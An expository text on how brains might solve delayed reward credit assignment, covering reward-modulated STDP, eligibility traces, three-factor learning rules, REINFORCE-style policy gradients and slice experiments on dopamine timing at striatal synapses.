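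Suppose two neurons each fire at random once a second on average. After any spike of the first, the second has about a 5% chance of firing within 50 milliseconds. Such a pairing therefore happens by chance about once in 20 seconds, which is the figure Izhikevich gives. (It counts one order of firing. Pairings in either order happen about once in 10 seconds.)

In a two-second wait, there is a 75% chance that both neurons fire at least once, but only an 18% chance that they fire within 50 milliseconds of each other. So the tag usually lasts through the wait with little change.

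### Strengthening one synapse among 80,000

Izhikevich tested the rule in a simulated network of 1,000 neurons, 800 of them excitatory, with 100,000 synapses. Each neuron connects at random to 10% of the others and fires about once a second. Only the 80,000 synapses from excitatory neurons can change, and their strengths range from 0 to 4 millivolts, with most below 0.1.

In the first simulation, Izhikevich picked one excitatory synapse at random and set its strength to zero. Whenever its postsynaptic neuron fired within 10 milliseconds after its presynaptic neuron, the whole network received a burst of dopamine 1 to 3 seconds later. At first, this pairing happened by chance every few minutes. In 42 of 50 runs, the chosen synapse reached the maximum strength of 4 millivolts within an hour of simulated time, after about 40 rewards. No other synapse reached the maximum. The rewards also became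 about three times as frequent, because a stronger synapse makes the pairing more likely.

A single reward could not have identified the synapse. When neurons fire once per second, the kind of spike pairing that is rewarded occurs at each synapse about once every 100 seconds, so around 800 of the 80,000 synapses acquire a similar tag every second. During a two-second wait for the reward, about 1,600 synapses acquire tags more recent than the chosen synapse's.

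Repetition singles out the chosen synapse because it has a tag before every reward, while any other synapse acquires one in only about 2% of the waits. If the neurons fire independently, the chance that even one of the others is tagged in ten or more of 40 waits is less than one in a thousand. Pairings in the reverse order are just as common and cancel the other synapses' accidental gains.

The task is easy for the rule, however, because the same event earns the reward and leaves a positive tag at the chosen synapse. A lever press, by contrast, depends on many neurons, and no single synapse registers it.

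### Picking out one rewarded stimulus

The second simulation is a version of Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that a stimulus predicts a reward. Izhikevich chose 100 random sets of 50 neurons to represent 100 stimuli. To present a stimulus, he made all 50 neurons in its set fire at once. The stimuli came in random order, about five per second. Only one of the 100 led to a reward, after a random delay of up to one second, so the network received a reward about every 20 seconds. A few irrelevant stimuli often came between the rewarded stimulus and its reward.

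When the 50 neurons of the rewarded stimulus fire, they happen to make a few other neurons fire just afterwards. The synapses between them acquire positive tags, and the dopamine then strengthens the tagged synapses. The next time the stimulus appears, it makes more neurons fire and tags more synapses. After about 100 rewards, within the first hour, the network responds much more strongly to this stimulus than at the start, and the synapses leading from the stimulus's 50 neurons are much stronger than average.

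The irrelevant stimuli leave tags in the same way, and some occur closer to the reward. But if the delays are spread evenly up to one second, any given irrelevant stimulus occurs during only about one in 40 of them. *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* cites later work by Mikaitis and colleagues, who reproduced this kind of conditioning in real time on a digital machine built to simulate spiking neurons.

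### Learning which response earns the reward

In the third simulation, the network had to respond to a stimulus with one of two movements. One group of 50 neurons represented the stimulus, and two other groups of 50, A and B, represented the movements. Izhikevich made the stimulus neurons fire and counted the spikes in A and B over the next 20 milliseconds. The group with more spikes determined the movement.

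For the first 400 trials, Izhikevich rewarded only response A, after a delay of up to one second. Both responses were equally likely at first, but the probability of A rose to nearly 80% in fewer than 100 trials. When he began rewarding B instead, B became the more likely response in fewer than 50 trials. He repeated the experiment 20 times with different random groups, and the network learned the correct response every time.

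The reward also strengthened connections to any B neurons that fired on a trial that A won, so the credit was not entirely selective. Izhikevich suggests that inhibition between the two groups would sharpen the difference. The trials were 10 seconds apart, with only one response in each, so the network did not have to distinguish the rewarded response from later ones, as a rat must when it scratches and sniffs between the press and the pellet.

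### Moving the dopamine response to an earlier cue

In the fourth simulation, the network's own activity released the dopamine, which the experimenter had delivered in the first three. Izhikevich chose 100 neurons to represent the part of the cortex that activates dopamine neurons in the midbrain, and each spike from this group released a little dopamine. Another group represented the reward, such as the taste of food, and began with the strongest possible connections to the dopamine-releasing group.

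For the first 100 trials, the reward came alone and produced a burst of dopamine. For the next 100, a cue came about one second before the reward. After a few of these trials, the dopamine-releasing neurons began to respond to the cue, and their response to the reward slowly shrank. When another cue was added one second before the first, the response moved to the earlier cue.

The network's random connections let STDP do this, even though it works over milliseconds and the events are a second apart. When the cue neurons fire, they set off a few of the reward neurons, which set off a few of the dopamine-releasing neurons. This happens within tens of milliseconds, so the synapses leading directly from the cue neurons to the dopamine-releasing group acquire positive tags. The actual reward comes a second later, and its dopamine strengthens the tagged synapses.

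With training, the dopamine-releasing neurons often fire before the reward neurons can affect them. This often reverses the order of spikes at the synapses from the reward neurons, and those synapses weaken.

The shift resembles the way value moves back from a reward to the cues before it in temporal-difference (TD) learning. But Izhikevich points out that the model's dopamine signal is not a true TD error. If the expected reward does not come, dopamine does not dip below its baseline, because nothing in the network tracks when the reward is due. The model also differs from animals when the reward comes without its cue after training. Its response is weak, because the connections from the reward group have weakened, while recordings from animals show a strong response.

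### Firing rates and the need for depression

The argument from rare coincidences depends on slow firing. The number of chance pairings grows with the product of the two neurons' firing rates. If each neuron fires ten times a second, a presynaptic spike will precede a postsynaptic spike by less than 50 milliseconds about five times a second. In a three-second wait, these pairings would change the tag about 15 times, and pairings in the reverse order would change it about as often.

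Izhikevich expected the rule to fail when a stimulus or action consists of a change in firing rate, because a burst of fast firing produces many pairings in random order, and these weaken the synapse on average. The rule depends on precise patterns, such as 50 neurons firing at the same moment. In the Pavlovian simulation, the rewarded stimulus adds, removes or shifts a single spike in each of its 50 neurons, so one cannot tell from their average firing rates when it appears.

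The rule also works only if depression outweighs potentiation. In the model, the area under the depression part of the STDP curve is 50% larger than the area under the potentiation part. When neurons fire at random, a gap of any given length between their spikes is equally likely whichever neuron fires first, so chance pairings weaken synapses on average. If potentiation were larger, every burst of dopamine would strengthen synapses all over the network, whether or not they had contributed to the reward.

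A model of a single neuron suggests what happens without this bias. Kotajima, Furuichi and Kohno (2026), in *Dopamine modulation of spike-timing-dependent plasticity for spatio-temporal spike pattern detection*, used an STDP curve based on an experiment in which, with dopamine present, the synapse strengthened regardless of which neuron fired first. Their simulated neuron had 2,000 inputs and had to fire whenever a certain 50-millisecond pattern appeared among random spikes. When this curve applied throughout the pattern, the neuron gave false alarms in every run.

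In a version where the pattern was less frequent and dopamine faded gradually, a weaker dose of dopamine raised the share of runs with at least 98% detection and no false alarms from 18% to 44%. Results were best when dopamine was released 10 milliseconds after the pattern appeared. False alarms returned with larger doses or when dopamine was released without delay. The model has no tags and covers delays of at most 30 milliseconds, so it tests the balance between potentiation and depression but not the link to a late reward.

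### Two related models

Răzvan Florian published a similar rule in the same year as Izhikevich, in *Reinforcement Learning Through Modulation of Spike-Timing-Dependent Synaptic Plasticity* (2007). Florian derived his rule by applying an existing reinforcement learning algorithm to neurons that fire partly at random, whereas Izhikevich had started from experiments on dopamine and synapses. Florian then tested two simplified versions of his rule, and only the one with an eligibility trace could learn from delayed rewards.

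Florian's networks learned to respond when exactly one of two inputs was active, whether the inputs were coded by spike times or by firing rates. They also learned to produce a target pattern of firing rates. Reward-modulated STDP can therefore work with firing rates in some conditions. One difference is that Florian's reward signal could be negative, so it could punish unwanted spikes directly.

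Legenstein, Pecevski and Maass (2008), in *A Learning Theory for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity with Application to Biofeedback*, worked out when such rules succeed. In simplified form, their main equation for the average change in a synapse's strength is

average rate of change = ∫∫ f(s) × W(r) × ν(r) × D(s, r) dr ds

Here r is the gap between a presynaptic and a postsynaptic spike, W(r) is the STDP change for that gap, and ν(r) is how often such pairs occur. The function f(s) gives the tag remaining after s seconds, and D(s, r) is the average reward signal s seconds after such a pair.

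If a synapse has nothing to do with the reward, D is the average signal. In Izhikevich's model this average is positive, so unrelated synapses undergo ordinary STDP, and only the bias towards depression stops them from growing. Legenstein and colleagues use a signal whose average is zero, so the average change at unrelated synapses is also close to zero.

They applied the theory to an experiment by Fetz and Baker, who gave monkeys food for raising the firing rate of a single neuron in the cortex. The monkeys could see the neuron's rate on a meter and learned to change it within minutes. The simulation of this experiment had 4,000 neurons, and all 142,813 synapses between excitatory neurons received the same reward signal. Over 20 minutes of simulated time, the rewarded neuron's rate rose from about 4 to 12 spikes per second, while the other neurons' rates hardly changed. In a second simulation,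 the rule raised one neuron's rate while lowering another's, then reversed both changes when the rewards switched.

This mainly tested structural credit assignment, because the reward signal began only 200 milliseconds after each spike. But the neurons fired about 4.6 times a second, much more often than those in Izhikevich's network. By the same calculation as before, each pair of neurons would have a chance pairing about once a second, yet the rule still found the right neuron.

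The theory also shows that some random firing is necessary. A silent neuron never produces the spikes that would leave tags at its synapses, so no reward can make it fire more. But the rule worked badly when noise caused too many of a neuron's spikes, so Legenstein and colleagues had to choose the rewarded neuron from a group that received less injected noise.

In another task, a neuron had to reproduce the spike times of a target neuron. Legenstein and colleagues derived conditions for success and tested six combinations of settings. Four of these broke the conditions, and learning failed in exactly those four. One condition concerns the tag, which should be large when the reward arrives and small at other times. The measure is the tag's value at the reward delay T divided by the total area under its curve. For a tag that decays exponentially with time constant τ, this is

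e^(−T/τ) / τ

which is largest when τ equals T. For a reward that always comes after three seconds, a time constant of three seconds gives a ratio about 2.5 times as high as Izhikevich's one second. A longer time constant would keep more of the tag until the reward, but it would also keep more of everything else.

With this rule, a neuron reading the activity of a 540-neuron network learned to distinguish the spoken words "one" and "two", but it could not learn to recognise words regardless of the speaker. In earlier work, a simpler non-spiking unit trained on correct answers had learned to do so.

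### Rare correlations without precise spikes

Soltoggio and Steil (2013), in *Solving the distal reward problem with rare correlations*, argue that the key requirement is for tags to form rarely, and that precise spike timing is only one way to achieve this. Their network uses firing rates instead of spikes, and its Hebbian rule has a threshold so that only unusually strong correlations between two neurons form tags. With this rule, a randomly connected network learned both Pavlovian conditioning and rewarded responses even when rewards were delayed.

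This result contradicts Izhikevich's view that learning mechanisms based on firing rates would fail, but it supports his explanation of why the tags survive until the reward arrives. Chance pairings are rare in his network because of slow firing and the short STDP window, and in Soltoggio and Steil's because of the threshold. Unlike the fixed STDP window, a threshold can be raised when rewards come later.

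Longer delays require such an adjustment. With a one-second time constant and a chance pairing every 20 seconds, a synapse averages 0.05 chance pairings per time constant. Lengthening the time constant to 30 seconds to match a longer delay would raise that average to 1.5. Chance pairings would then have to occur only once every ten minutes to bring it back to 0.05.

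## What must the broadcast signal say?

The broadcast signal should carry the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. For most learning rules, the expectation must also be specific to the task. In the models from the previous section, Izhikevich's dopamine signal is always positive, while that of Legenstein and colleagues averages zero. This choice determines whether synapses unrelated to the reward will change anyway.

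### The general three-factor rule

A three-factor rule changes a synapse according to the activity of the presynaptic neuron, the state of the postsynaptic neuron, and a signal M that comes from outside both. Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, write its most general form as

dw/dt = F(M, pre, post)

where w is the synapse's strength and F can be any function. In most models, the two neurons set an eligibility trace e, and the signal multiplies it:

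de/dt = −e/τ + H(pre, post)

dw/dt = M × e

Here τ is the trace's time constant and H is a Hebbian term, such as the change set by STDP. If M is a brief pulse at the end of a trial, the change over the whole trial is

Δw = M × e

where e is what remains of the trace at that moment. When M is negative, a synapse with a positive trace becomes weaker.

A chemical's concentration cannot fall below zero, so M usually stands for its deviation from a running average. Gerstner and colleagues suggest that one neuromodulator could instead carry the positive values of M and another the negative values.

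### Learning and drift

Both M and e vary from trial to trial. We can write each as its average plus a deviation, M = M̄ + m and e = ē + ε, and multiply:

M × e = M̄ē + M̄ε + ēm + mε

The deviations average zero, so the two middle terms disappear over many trials. The average of mε is the covariance of M and e, which is positive if the two tend to be above average on the same trials. The average change in strength is therefore

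average Δw = Cov(M, e) + M̄ × ē

*Functional Requirements for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity* (Frémaux, Sprekeler and Gerstner, 2010) bases its analysis on this equation. Only the covariance depends on whether activity at the synapse is correlated with reward. The product of the averages is drift, the change the Hebbian rule would produce if M were constant.

Suppose that the reward averages 0.5 and that the trace at a synapse involved in scratching averages 0.1. Scratching has no effect on the reward, so the covariance between trace and reward is zero, but the synapse still gains 0.05 per trial. A synapse that does help to produce the reward, with the same average trace and a covariance of 0.01, gains 0.06. Only 0.01 of that comes from the covariance, and the other 0.05 is the same drift that the scratching synapse undergoes.

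Izhikevich's model relies on a negative drift, caused by its bias towards depression, so that only a synapse with a large enough covariance can grow. Frémaux and Gerstner point out that this suits a task in which one particular connection should become strong and all the others weak. For a wider range of tasks, the drift should be close to zero, which requires the average trace or the average signal to be zero.

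### A trace that averages zero

In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) described a family of rules with such a trace and named it REINFORCE. These are policy-gradient rules, meaning they change the weights, on average, in a direction that increases the expected reward.

The simplest case is a neuron with one input x and one weight w. On each trial it either fires (y = 1), with probability p, or stays silent (y = 0). The probability depends on the weighted input s = wx through the S-shaped curve

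p = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), so a small increase in w raises p at a rate of p(1 − p)x.

Let r₁ be the average reward when the neuron fires and r₀ the average reward when it is silent. The expected reward is pr₁ + (1 − p)r₀, and it rises with w at the rate

(r₁ − r₀) × p(1 − p)x

The neuron receives only one reward per trial, so it cannot compare r₁ with r₀ directly. Williams's rule makes the comparison over many trials. It sets the trace to (y − p)x and changes the weight by

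Δw = α × r × (y − p)x

where α is the learning rate. With probability p the neuron fires and its trace is (1 − p)x. With probability 1 − p it stays silent and its trace is −px. Leaving out α, the average change is

p × r₁ × (1 − p)x − (1 − p) × r₀ × px = (r₁ − r₀) × p(1 − p)x

This is exactly the rate at which the expected reward rises with w. The average trace is p(1 − p)x − (1 − p)px, which is zero, so there is no drift whatever the average signal may be. If p is 0.2 and x is 1, for example, each spike leaves a trace of 0.8 and each silence leaves −0.2, and there are four silences for every spike. (With several inputs, each weight has its own trace of the same form.)

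To deal with delays, Williams considered episodes of several steps with a single reward at the end. His rule sums each weight's traces over all the steps and multiplies the sum by the reward. Versions for spiking neurons, such as Florian's 2007 rule, let the trace decay so that recent spikes get more credit.

Williams also allowed the rule to subtract a baseline b from the reward, which could be a running average of past rewards or a prediction based on the current input. As long as b does not depend on the neuron's current output, it leaves the average change the same, because the trace averages zero. It can greatly reduce the scatter, however. Suppose a neuron with p = 0.5 and x = 1 earns a reward of 11 when it fires and 10 when it does not:

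| Output | Trace | Change without a baseline | Change with a baseline of 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires, reward 11 | +0.5 | +5.5 | +0.25 |
| Silent, reward 10 | −0.5 | −5.0 | +0.25 |
| Average | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

With the baseline, every trial moves the weight by the right amount, whereas without it the weight swings up and down by about twenty times the useful change. Frémaux and colleagues show that the weight changes scatter least when the baseline is the average of R × e² divided by the average of e², where R is the reward. This is close to the average reward if the reward depends on many neurons, because the reward is then only weakly related to any single neuron's trace.

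### A signal that averages zero

The trace in STDP does not generally average zero, so the other way to stop drift is to subtract the expected reward from the signal. Frémaux and colleagues tested how exact the subtraction has to be. They simulated five neurons that received the same one-second pattern of spikes from 50 inputs on every trial. Each neuron had a target sequence of spikes. When the pattern ended, all the synapses received the same number, based on how closely the five outputs matched their targets on average. The traces had a time constant of half a second.

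Both reward-modulated STDP and a policy-gradient rule learned the task when the signal was the reward minus its running average. Frémaux and colleagues then added a constant to the signal. A constant of about a quarter of the reward's standard deviation was enough to stop reward-modulated STDP from learning. When the signal averaged about 0.4 standard deviations below zero, the neurons did worse after training than before.

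The policy-gradient rule tolerated these shifts much better, and lowering its learning rate recovered most of the lost performance. Lowering the learning rate did not fix reward-modulated STDP, which suggests that the problem there was drift, since a lower rate reduces scatter but not drift. The timing errors were also consistent with drift. Ordinary STDP makes a neuron fire earlier and earlier in a repeated pattern, and the neurons' first spikes came too early with a positive constant and too late with a negative one.

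Frémaux and colleagues predict that if the brain learns from reward in this way, experiments should find that synapses in the areas involved hardly change when dopamine is at its baseline, whatever the timing of the spikes.

### Why the expectation must be specific to the task

A signal can average zero overall and still cause drift. Suppose an animal alternates at random between task A, where its reward averages 0.8, and task B, where it averages 0.2. A single running average of reward settles at 0.5, so the signal, which is reward minus that average, has a mean of +0.3 during task A and −0.3 during task B.

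If a synapse's trace averages 0.1 in task A, its weight drifts up by 0.03 per trial. Task B cancels this drift only if the synapse's trace has the same average there. A synapse whose input is active only in task A keeps the full upward drift, and one whose input is active only in task B drifts down. Using separate baselines, 0.8 for task A and 0.2 for task B, removes both drifts.

In simulations by Frémaux and colleagues, reward-modulated STDP with one shared baseline could not learn even two patterns. In one run, performance improved on both for about 4,000 trials, while their rewards happened to stay similar. Then a small gap opened between the rewards, the drift widened it, and performance fell back to where it had started.

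Keeping a separate running average for each pattern solved the problem. In reinforcement learning, the part of a system that supplies such expectations is called a critic. The part of the pole-balancing program that learned to predict failure was also a critic. With a critic, reward-modulated STDP learned at least 32 patterns at once. The policy-gradient rule worked without a critic but did better with one, because its weights then varied less from trial to trial.

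The same held in a larger network, where 200 output neurons controlled a movement through three-dimensional space and had to learn two different paths. When the tasks came in blocks of 500 trials with long breaks between them, a single running average had time to adjust to each task and worked as well as a critic. People also find it harder to learn several movements at once than one after another. Frémaux and colleagues suggest that an imperfect critic could be one reason, though a new task may also disturb the memory of the previous one.

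Reward-modulated STDP needs a critic, which is a serious problem for it as a theory of the brain. In the simulations, the computer program kept the averages. A brain would have to learn them, and it could not use reward-modulated STDP to do so, because that rule works only once the expectations are right. Some other rule, such as temporal-difference (TD) learning, would have to train the critic, whereas a policy-gradient rule could train both the critic and the rest of the network.

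Stopping drift does not guarantee learning. A policy-gradient rule with its sign reversed has no drift but reduces the reward. Drift can even help in simple cases. If the most active neuron determines the action and rewards are rare, a general tendency to strengthen synapses after a reward favours the right ones.

### Two meanings of "expected"

TD learning also uses the difference between what happens and what the learner expected, but Frémaux and Gerstner point out that "expected" has a different meaning there. In reward-modulated STDP, the expected reward is the average for the current task, and proper learning can begin only once this average is accurate, so that the signal averages zero. In TD learning, the expectation is the value of the current state. A nonzero average error corrects this prediction, and learning stops when the average error reaches zero.

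So the product of averages, which is harmful drift in reward-modulated STDP, does useful work in TD learning. This also affects speed. Rules that rely on covariance typically need thousands of trials, because each trial's change is mostly chance. TD rules can learn in a few trials, provided that the presynaptic neurons already represent the animal's situation well. (Recordings of dopamine neurons can help to show which kind of expectation the brain uses.)

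Frémaux and Gerstner list five signals that could multiply the same trace:

| Signal M | Resulting rule | Effect of M̄ × ē |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus average reward for the task | Covariance rule | None, once the average is accurate |
| TD error | TD learning | Corrects the predictions |
| Reward alone | Izhikevich's rule | Weakens synapses in general |
| Surprise or novelty | Learning of unexpected events | Stores what is active at the time |
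| A constant | Ordinary Hebbian learning | Accounts for all the change |

### The noise from sharing one number

Even a signal with the right average is inherently limited when many neurons affect the same reward, because it mixes each neuron's contribution with the others'.

Suppose N neurons each fire with probability 0.5, the reward is the number that fire, and the signal is the reward minus its expected value, N/2. With an input of 1, each neuron has a trace of +0.5 or −0.5 under Williams's rule. A neuron's own contribution to the signal, multiplied by its trace, always gives a change of +0.25. The contributions of the other N − 1 neurons average zero, but they add noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 × √(N − 1).

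With 101 neurons, the noise in each trial is ten times as large as the useful change. Averaging over 100 trials reduces the noise to the size of the useful change. With 10,001 neurons, this takes 10,000 trials.

In *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, Werfel, Xie and Seung calculated the effect on learning speed exactly for a simple network in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. They compared two training methods. In direct gradient descent, each output unit receives its own error. In node perturbation, which is closely related to REINFORCE, each output unit adds a little random noise to its output, and all the units receive the same number, the resulting change in the total error. If the error falls, each unit shifts its weights in the direction of its own noise.

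With each method at its best learning rate, a network with ten outputs takes ten times as long to learn by node perturbation as by direct gradient descent, and one with 25 outputs takes 25 times as long. Werfel and colleagues simulated a network with 20 inputs and 25 outputs. According to their formulas, direct gradient descent halves this network's error in about 14 examples, while node perturbation needs about 350. A third method, which adds noise to each of the 500 weights instead of the 25 outputs, needs about 6,900.

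The difference disappears if all the methods use a very low learning rate, because the noise then averages out before the weights move far. But the direct method is then as slow as the others. Werfel and colleagues also found that training time grows no more slowly with network size when all the units are varied at once than when they are varied one at a time.

The relevant number is how many neurons affect the reward, which may be far fewer than receive the signal. In the biofeedback simulation by Legenstein and colleagues, only one neuron determined the reward, so noise from the others did not affect it. The 2005 journal version of *Learning curves* also cautions that the results depend on the inputs and the task, and that node perturbation can match the direct method when there are few outputs.

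### One signal for all, or one for each neuron

The obvious way around this limit is to send different signals to different neurons. Gerstner and colleagues distinguish three types of three-factor rule. In the table, i indexes the postsynaptic neuron.

| Type | Rule | What reaches the synapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dw/dt = e × M | The same signal for all neurons |
| 2 | dw/dt = e × hᵢ(M) | A shared signal that each neuron filters in its own way |
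| 3 | dw/dt = e × Mᵢ | A separate signal for each neuron |

The rules discussed so far are Type 1. Type 2 covers cases where a neuromodulator reaches only some neurons, so hᵢ is zero for the rest. It also covers networks in which each neuron multiplies the shared signal by its own fixed random number.

Type 3 includes backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks. Each neuron's signal is the sum of the errors in the next layer, weighted by the neuron's influence on them. This avoids the noise from other neurons, but it requires precisely tuned connections leading back from the output. Networks can still learn if fixed random connections replace the tuned ones. Gerstner and colleagues describe a model by Guerguiev and colleagues in which such connections carry the output errors to the upper branches of each neuron, and bursts of activity there pass the signal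 on to synapses lower down. E-prop, a rule for networks of spiking neurons, also combines eligibility traces with neuron-specific signals.

A chemical signal can vary from place to place. Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion of Neuromodulators for Temporal Credit Assignment*, simulated spiking networks in which only some neurons receive direct feedback about errors. The error signal spreads through the surrounding network, as a neuromodulator spreads through tissue, and each neuron learns from the local concentration. This improved learning on three standard tasks compared with e-prop alone. The result suggests that a brain could get some of the benefit of neuron-specific signals without a separate connection to every neuron.

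### Surprise and novelty

The third factor need not be related to reward. Gerstner and colleagues describe a baby in a cradle who waves his arms until, by chance, he grasps a toy hanging above him. He gets no food for this, but he can now turn the toy round and put it in his mouth. A burst of noradrenaline, acetylcholine or dopamine in response to these unexpected events could strengthen the synapses that produced the grasp.

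Novelty and surprise are different. *Fast adaptation to rule switching using neuronal surprise* (2024) defines a surprising event as one that does not match expectations. An animal with no expectations can find an image novel but not surprising.

A novelty signal could protect old memories. If every joint activation of two neurons changed the synapse between them, everyday experience would soon overwrite what the network had stored. Frémaux and Gerstner describe a network that has learned to recognise an apple and then sees a banana for the first time. Recognition fails, which triggers a novelty signal that reaches all the synapses but strengthens only those between neurons the banana has activated. Because this signal is always positive, it causes what would be considered drift in reward learning. Here the drift is intended, because the network should store whatever is active at the time.

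Surprise could instead control how fast a network learns. When a lever stops delivering food, old experience becomes a poor guide, so the animal should learn quickly from new events. In *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases* (2025), a surprise signal sets the learning rate. The direction of change comes from an error within each neuron, the difference between its firing rate and the rate predicted from part of its input.

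Surprise may also require different timing from reward, because a reward comes after the action while a surprise often coincides with the event to be learned. Gerstner and colleagues therefore expect traces for surprise to last about a second, with the strongest effect when the signal and the event are nearly simultaneous.

### Different dopamine rules for different functions

Even the right signal's effect depends on how the synapse responds to it. Sosis and Rubin (2025), in *Distinct dopaminergic spike-timing-dependent plasticity rules are suited to different functional roles*, compared three dopamine-dependent versions of STDP, all with eligibility traces. They focused on synapses from the cortex to the striatum, the input layer of the basal ganglia, which are deep brain structures that help select actions.

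In one task, two neurons competed and the one with more spikes determined the action. In the other, a neuron had to learn the value of the situation. Each rule did well in some versions of the tasks, but none succeeded at both choosing actions and estimating values. Sosis and Rubin predict that the form of STDP varies between regions of the striatum with different functions.

The rule they consider most natural for these synapses worked well for choosing actions but poorly for estimating values. It keeps each strength w between 0 and 1 by multiplying every increase by 1 − w and every decrease by αw, where the constant α sets the relative size of decreases. If a synapse has a strength of 0.8 and a trace of 1, and α is 1, a dopamine signal of +0.1 raises its strength by 0.02, but a signal of −0.1 lowers it by 0.08. Dopamine signals that average zero will therefore still weaken the synapse,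 pulling it towards the middle of its range. This distorts estimates of value, which may explain why the rule estimated them poorly, but it may do less harm to a choice that depends only on which of two neurons fires more.

Learning to choose between two actions can be quick. Bahuguna, Verstynen and Rubin (2025), in *How cortico-basal ganglia-thalamic subnetworks can shift decision policies to increase reward rate*, simulated 300 versions of a spiking network modelled on the basal ganglia and the areas connected to them. One of two options always earned a reward and the other never did. After each choice, the synapses from cortex to striatum received a dopamine signal based on the reward prediction error. The networks started at chance and chose correctly about 90% of the time after 15 trials.

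Bahuguna and colleagues also tested whether learning mainly improved the networks' speed, accuracy, or reward rate (reward per unit of time). Faster choices leave time for more rewards but lead to more mistakes. The changes during learning were closer to the direction that best increases reward rate than to those that best improve speed or accuracy alone. When the better option was rewarded only 75% of the time, reward rate and accuracy fitted the changes about equally well.

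## Do real synapses keep eligibility traces, and for how long?

Experiments have found eligibility traces at synapses in several brain areas. In the striatum the traces last one to two seconds, and in the cortex they can last five seconds. Most of the evidence comes from brain slices, which are thin sections of tissue kept alive in a dish, where an experimenter can control when each event happens.

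To test for a trace, experimenters activate the neurons on both sides of a synapse, wait for the activity to end, and then deliver a neuromodulator. If the synapse changes, and neither the activity alone nor the neuromodulator given beforehand has the same effect, something at the synapse must have outlasted the activity.

Before anyone measured an eligibility trace, theorists had estimated how long it should last. Gerstner and colleagues describe a baby who reaches for a bottle of milk and succeeds on the third try. Suppose the reaches are a second apart and the milk comes a second after the last reach. With a time constant of 0.1 seconds, less than 0.01% of the successful reach's trace would remain when the milk arrives. With a time constant of 10 seconds, the two failed reaches would get 82% and 90% as much credit as the successful one. A time constant of one second reduces those figures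 to 14% and 37%. Reasoning this way, Gerstner and colleagues put the useful range for simple actions at about 0.2 to 2 seconds.

In an early direct test in 2012, Stijn Cassenaer and Gilles Laurent paired spikes in the locust brain and then injected octopamine, an insect neuromodulator related to noradrenaline. *A silent eligibility trace enables dopamine-dependent synaptic plasticity for reinforcement learning* (Shindou, Shindou and colleagues, 2018) reports that the octopamine weakened synapses between cells that had fired within a narrow interval of each other.

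### Dopamine and single spines in the striatum

*A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines* (Yagishita et al., 2014) reports experiments on single spines in slices of the mouse nucleus accumbens core. Damage to this region impaired learning from delayed food in Cardinal and Cheung's rats. Spines are the tiny bulbs on a neuron's branches that receive most of its excitatory input.

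The experimenters used a pulse of light to release glutamate, the transmitter of excitatory synapses, at one spine. Three spikes in the postsynaptic neuron followed immediately. They repeated this pairing ten times in one second. They also used light to make nearby dopamine fibres release dopamine for about 0.3 seconds, at various times before, during or after the pairing. After 15 rounds, they measured the spine's volume, which reflects the synapse's strength.

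Pairing without dopamine had no lasting effect. When dopamine came at the right time, the spine grew and the synapse passed more current.

Yagishita and colleagues' abstract gives the effective window as 0.3 to 2 seconds after the glutamate input. This is easy to misread because they counted the delay from the start of the one-second pairing. Gerstner and colleagues count it from the end, so the same results appear in the literature with two sets of numbers.

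| Start of dopamine, from the start of pairing | Start of dopamine, from the end of pairing | Effect on the spine |
|---|---|---|
| −1 second | −2 seconds | None |
| 0.6 seconds | −0.4 seconds | Largest growth |
| 1 second | 0 seconds | Growth |
| 2 seconds | 1 second | Some growth |
| 5 seconds | 4 seconds | None |

The longest gap that dopamine bridged was thus one second. Cesarano (2026), in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, cites the window as 0.3 to 2 seconds after the input in a discussion of behavioural therapy, and a reader could take this to mean a silent wait of up to two seconds. (Cesarano does warn against treating the figure as a fixed limit for teaching.)

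Shindou and colleagues object that Yagishita's group released dopamine during the pairing, not after it, so the experiment did not show a trace outlasting the activity. The 2-second row is an exception, because dopamine started one second after the pairing ended. But the effect was largest while the pairing was under way, so most of the evidence concerns precise timing more than a lasting trace.

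### A test with a silent gap

Shindou and colleagues designed their experiment to have a clear gap. They recorded from neurons in slices of the mouse dorsomedial striatum, a region next to the nucleus accumbens, and focused on cells with D1 dopamine receptors. Each very short pairing consisted of one presynaptic input followed 10 milliseconds later by a burst of three postsynaptic spikes. They repeated the pairing 60 times, once every ten seconds.

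Without dopamine, this pairing weakened the synapses by 32%. The weakening could hide any strengthening that occurred at the same time, so Shindou and colleagues also ran the experiment with nimodipine, a drug that prevented the weakening by blocking one kind of calcium channel. A flash of ultraviolet light released dopamine two seconds before the pairing, at the same time, or two or four seconds after it.

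| Dopamine release | Neurons | Change in strength with nimodipine (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds before | 5 | −8% ± 20% |
| Same time | 4 | +6% ± 15% |
| 2 seconds after | 7 | +27% ± 9% |
| 4 seconds after | 4 | +5% ± 14% |

Only dopamine at two seconds had a significant effect. Without nimodipine, the flash at two seconds cancelled the usual depression, but flashes at other times did not. The pairings came every ten seconds, so the flash two seconds before one pairing was also eight seconds after the previous one, and that group was therefore a second test of a long delay.

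The existence of a trace at two seconds is better supported than a peak there. In the table, the two-second and simultaneous groups differ by only 1.2 standard errors. The paper reports t = 2.16 with 12 degrees of freedom and P = 0.009 for the two-second group against neurons that received no dopamine, but that t value corresponds to a P of about 0.05. The result without nimodipine has stronger statistical support, with P = 0.004.

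The two striatal experiments agree better than they first appear to. Yagishita's group found an effect when dopamine arrived 0.6 to 2 seconds after the first spikes, but none at 5 seconds. Shindou's group found an effect at 2 seconds, but none at 0 or 4. A window that opens within the first second and closes before 4 seconds would fit both results.

In Shindou's experiments, pairing alone immediately weakened the synapses and left a trace that allowed later strengthening. This differs from the simplest three-factor rule, in which synapses don't change until the third factor arrives. Nimodipine blocked the weakening without removing the trace, so the two processes are separate.

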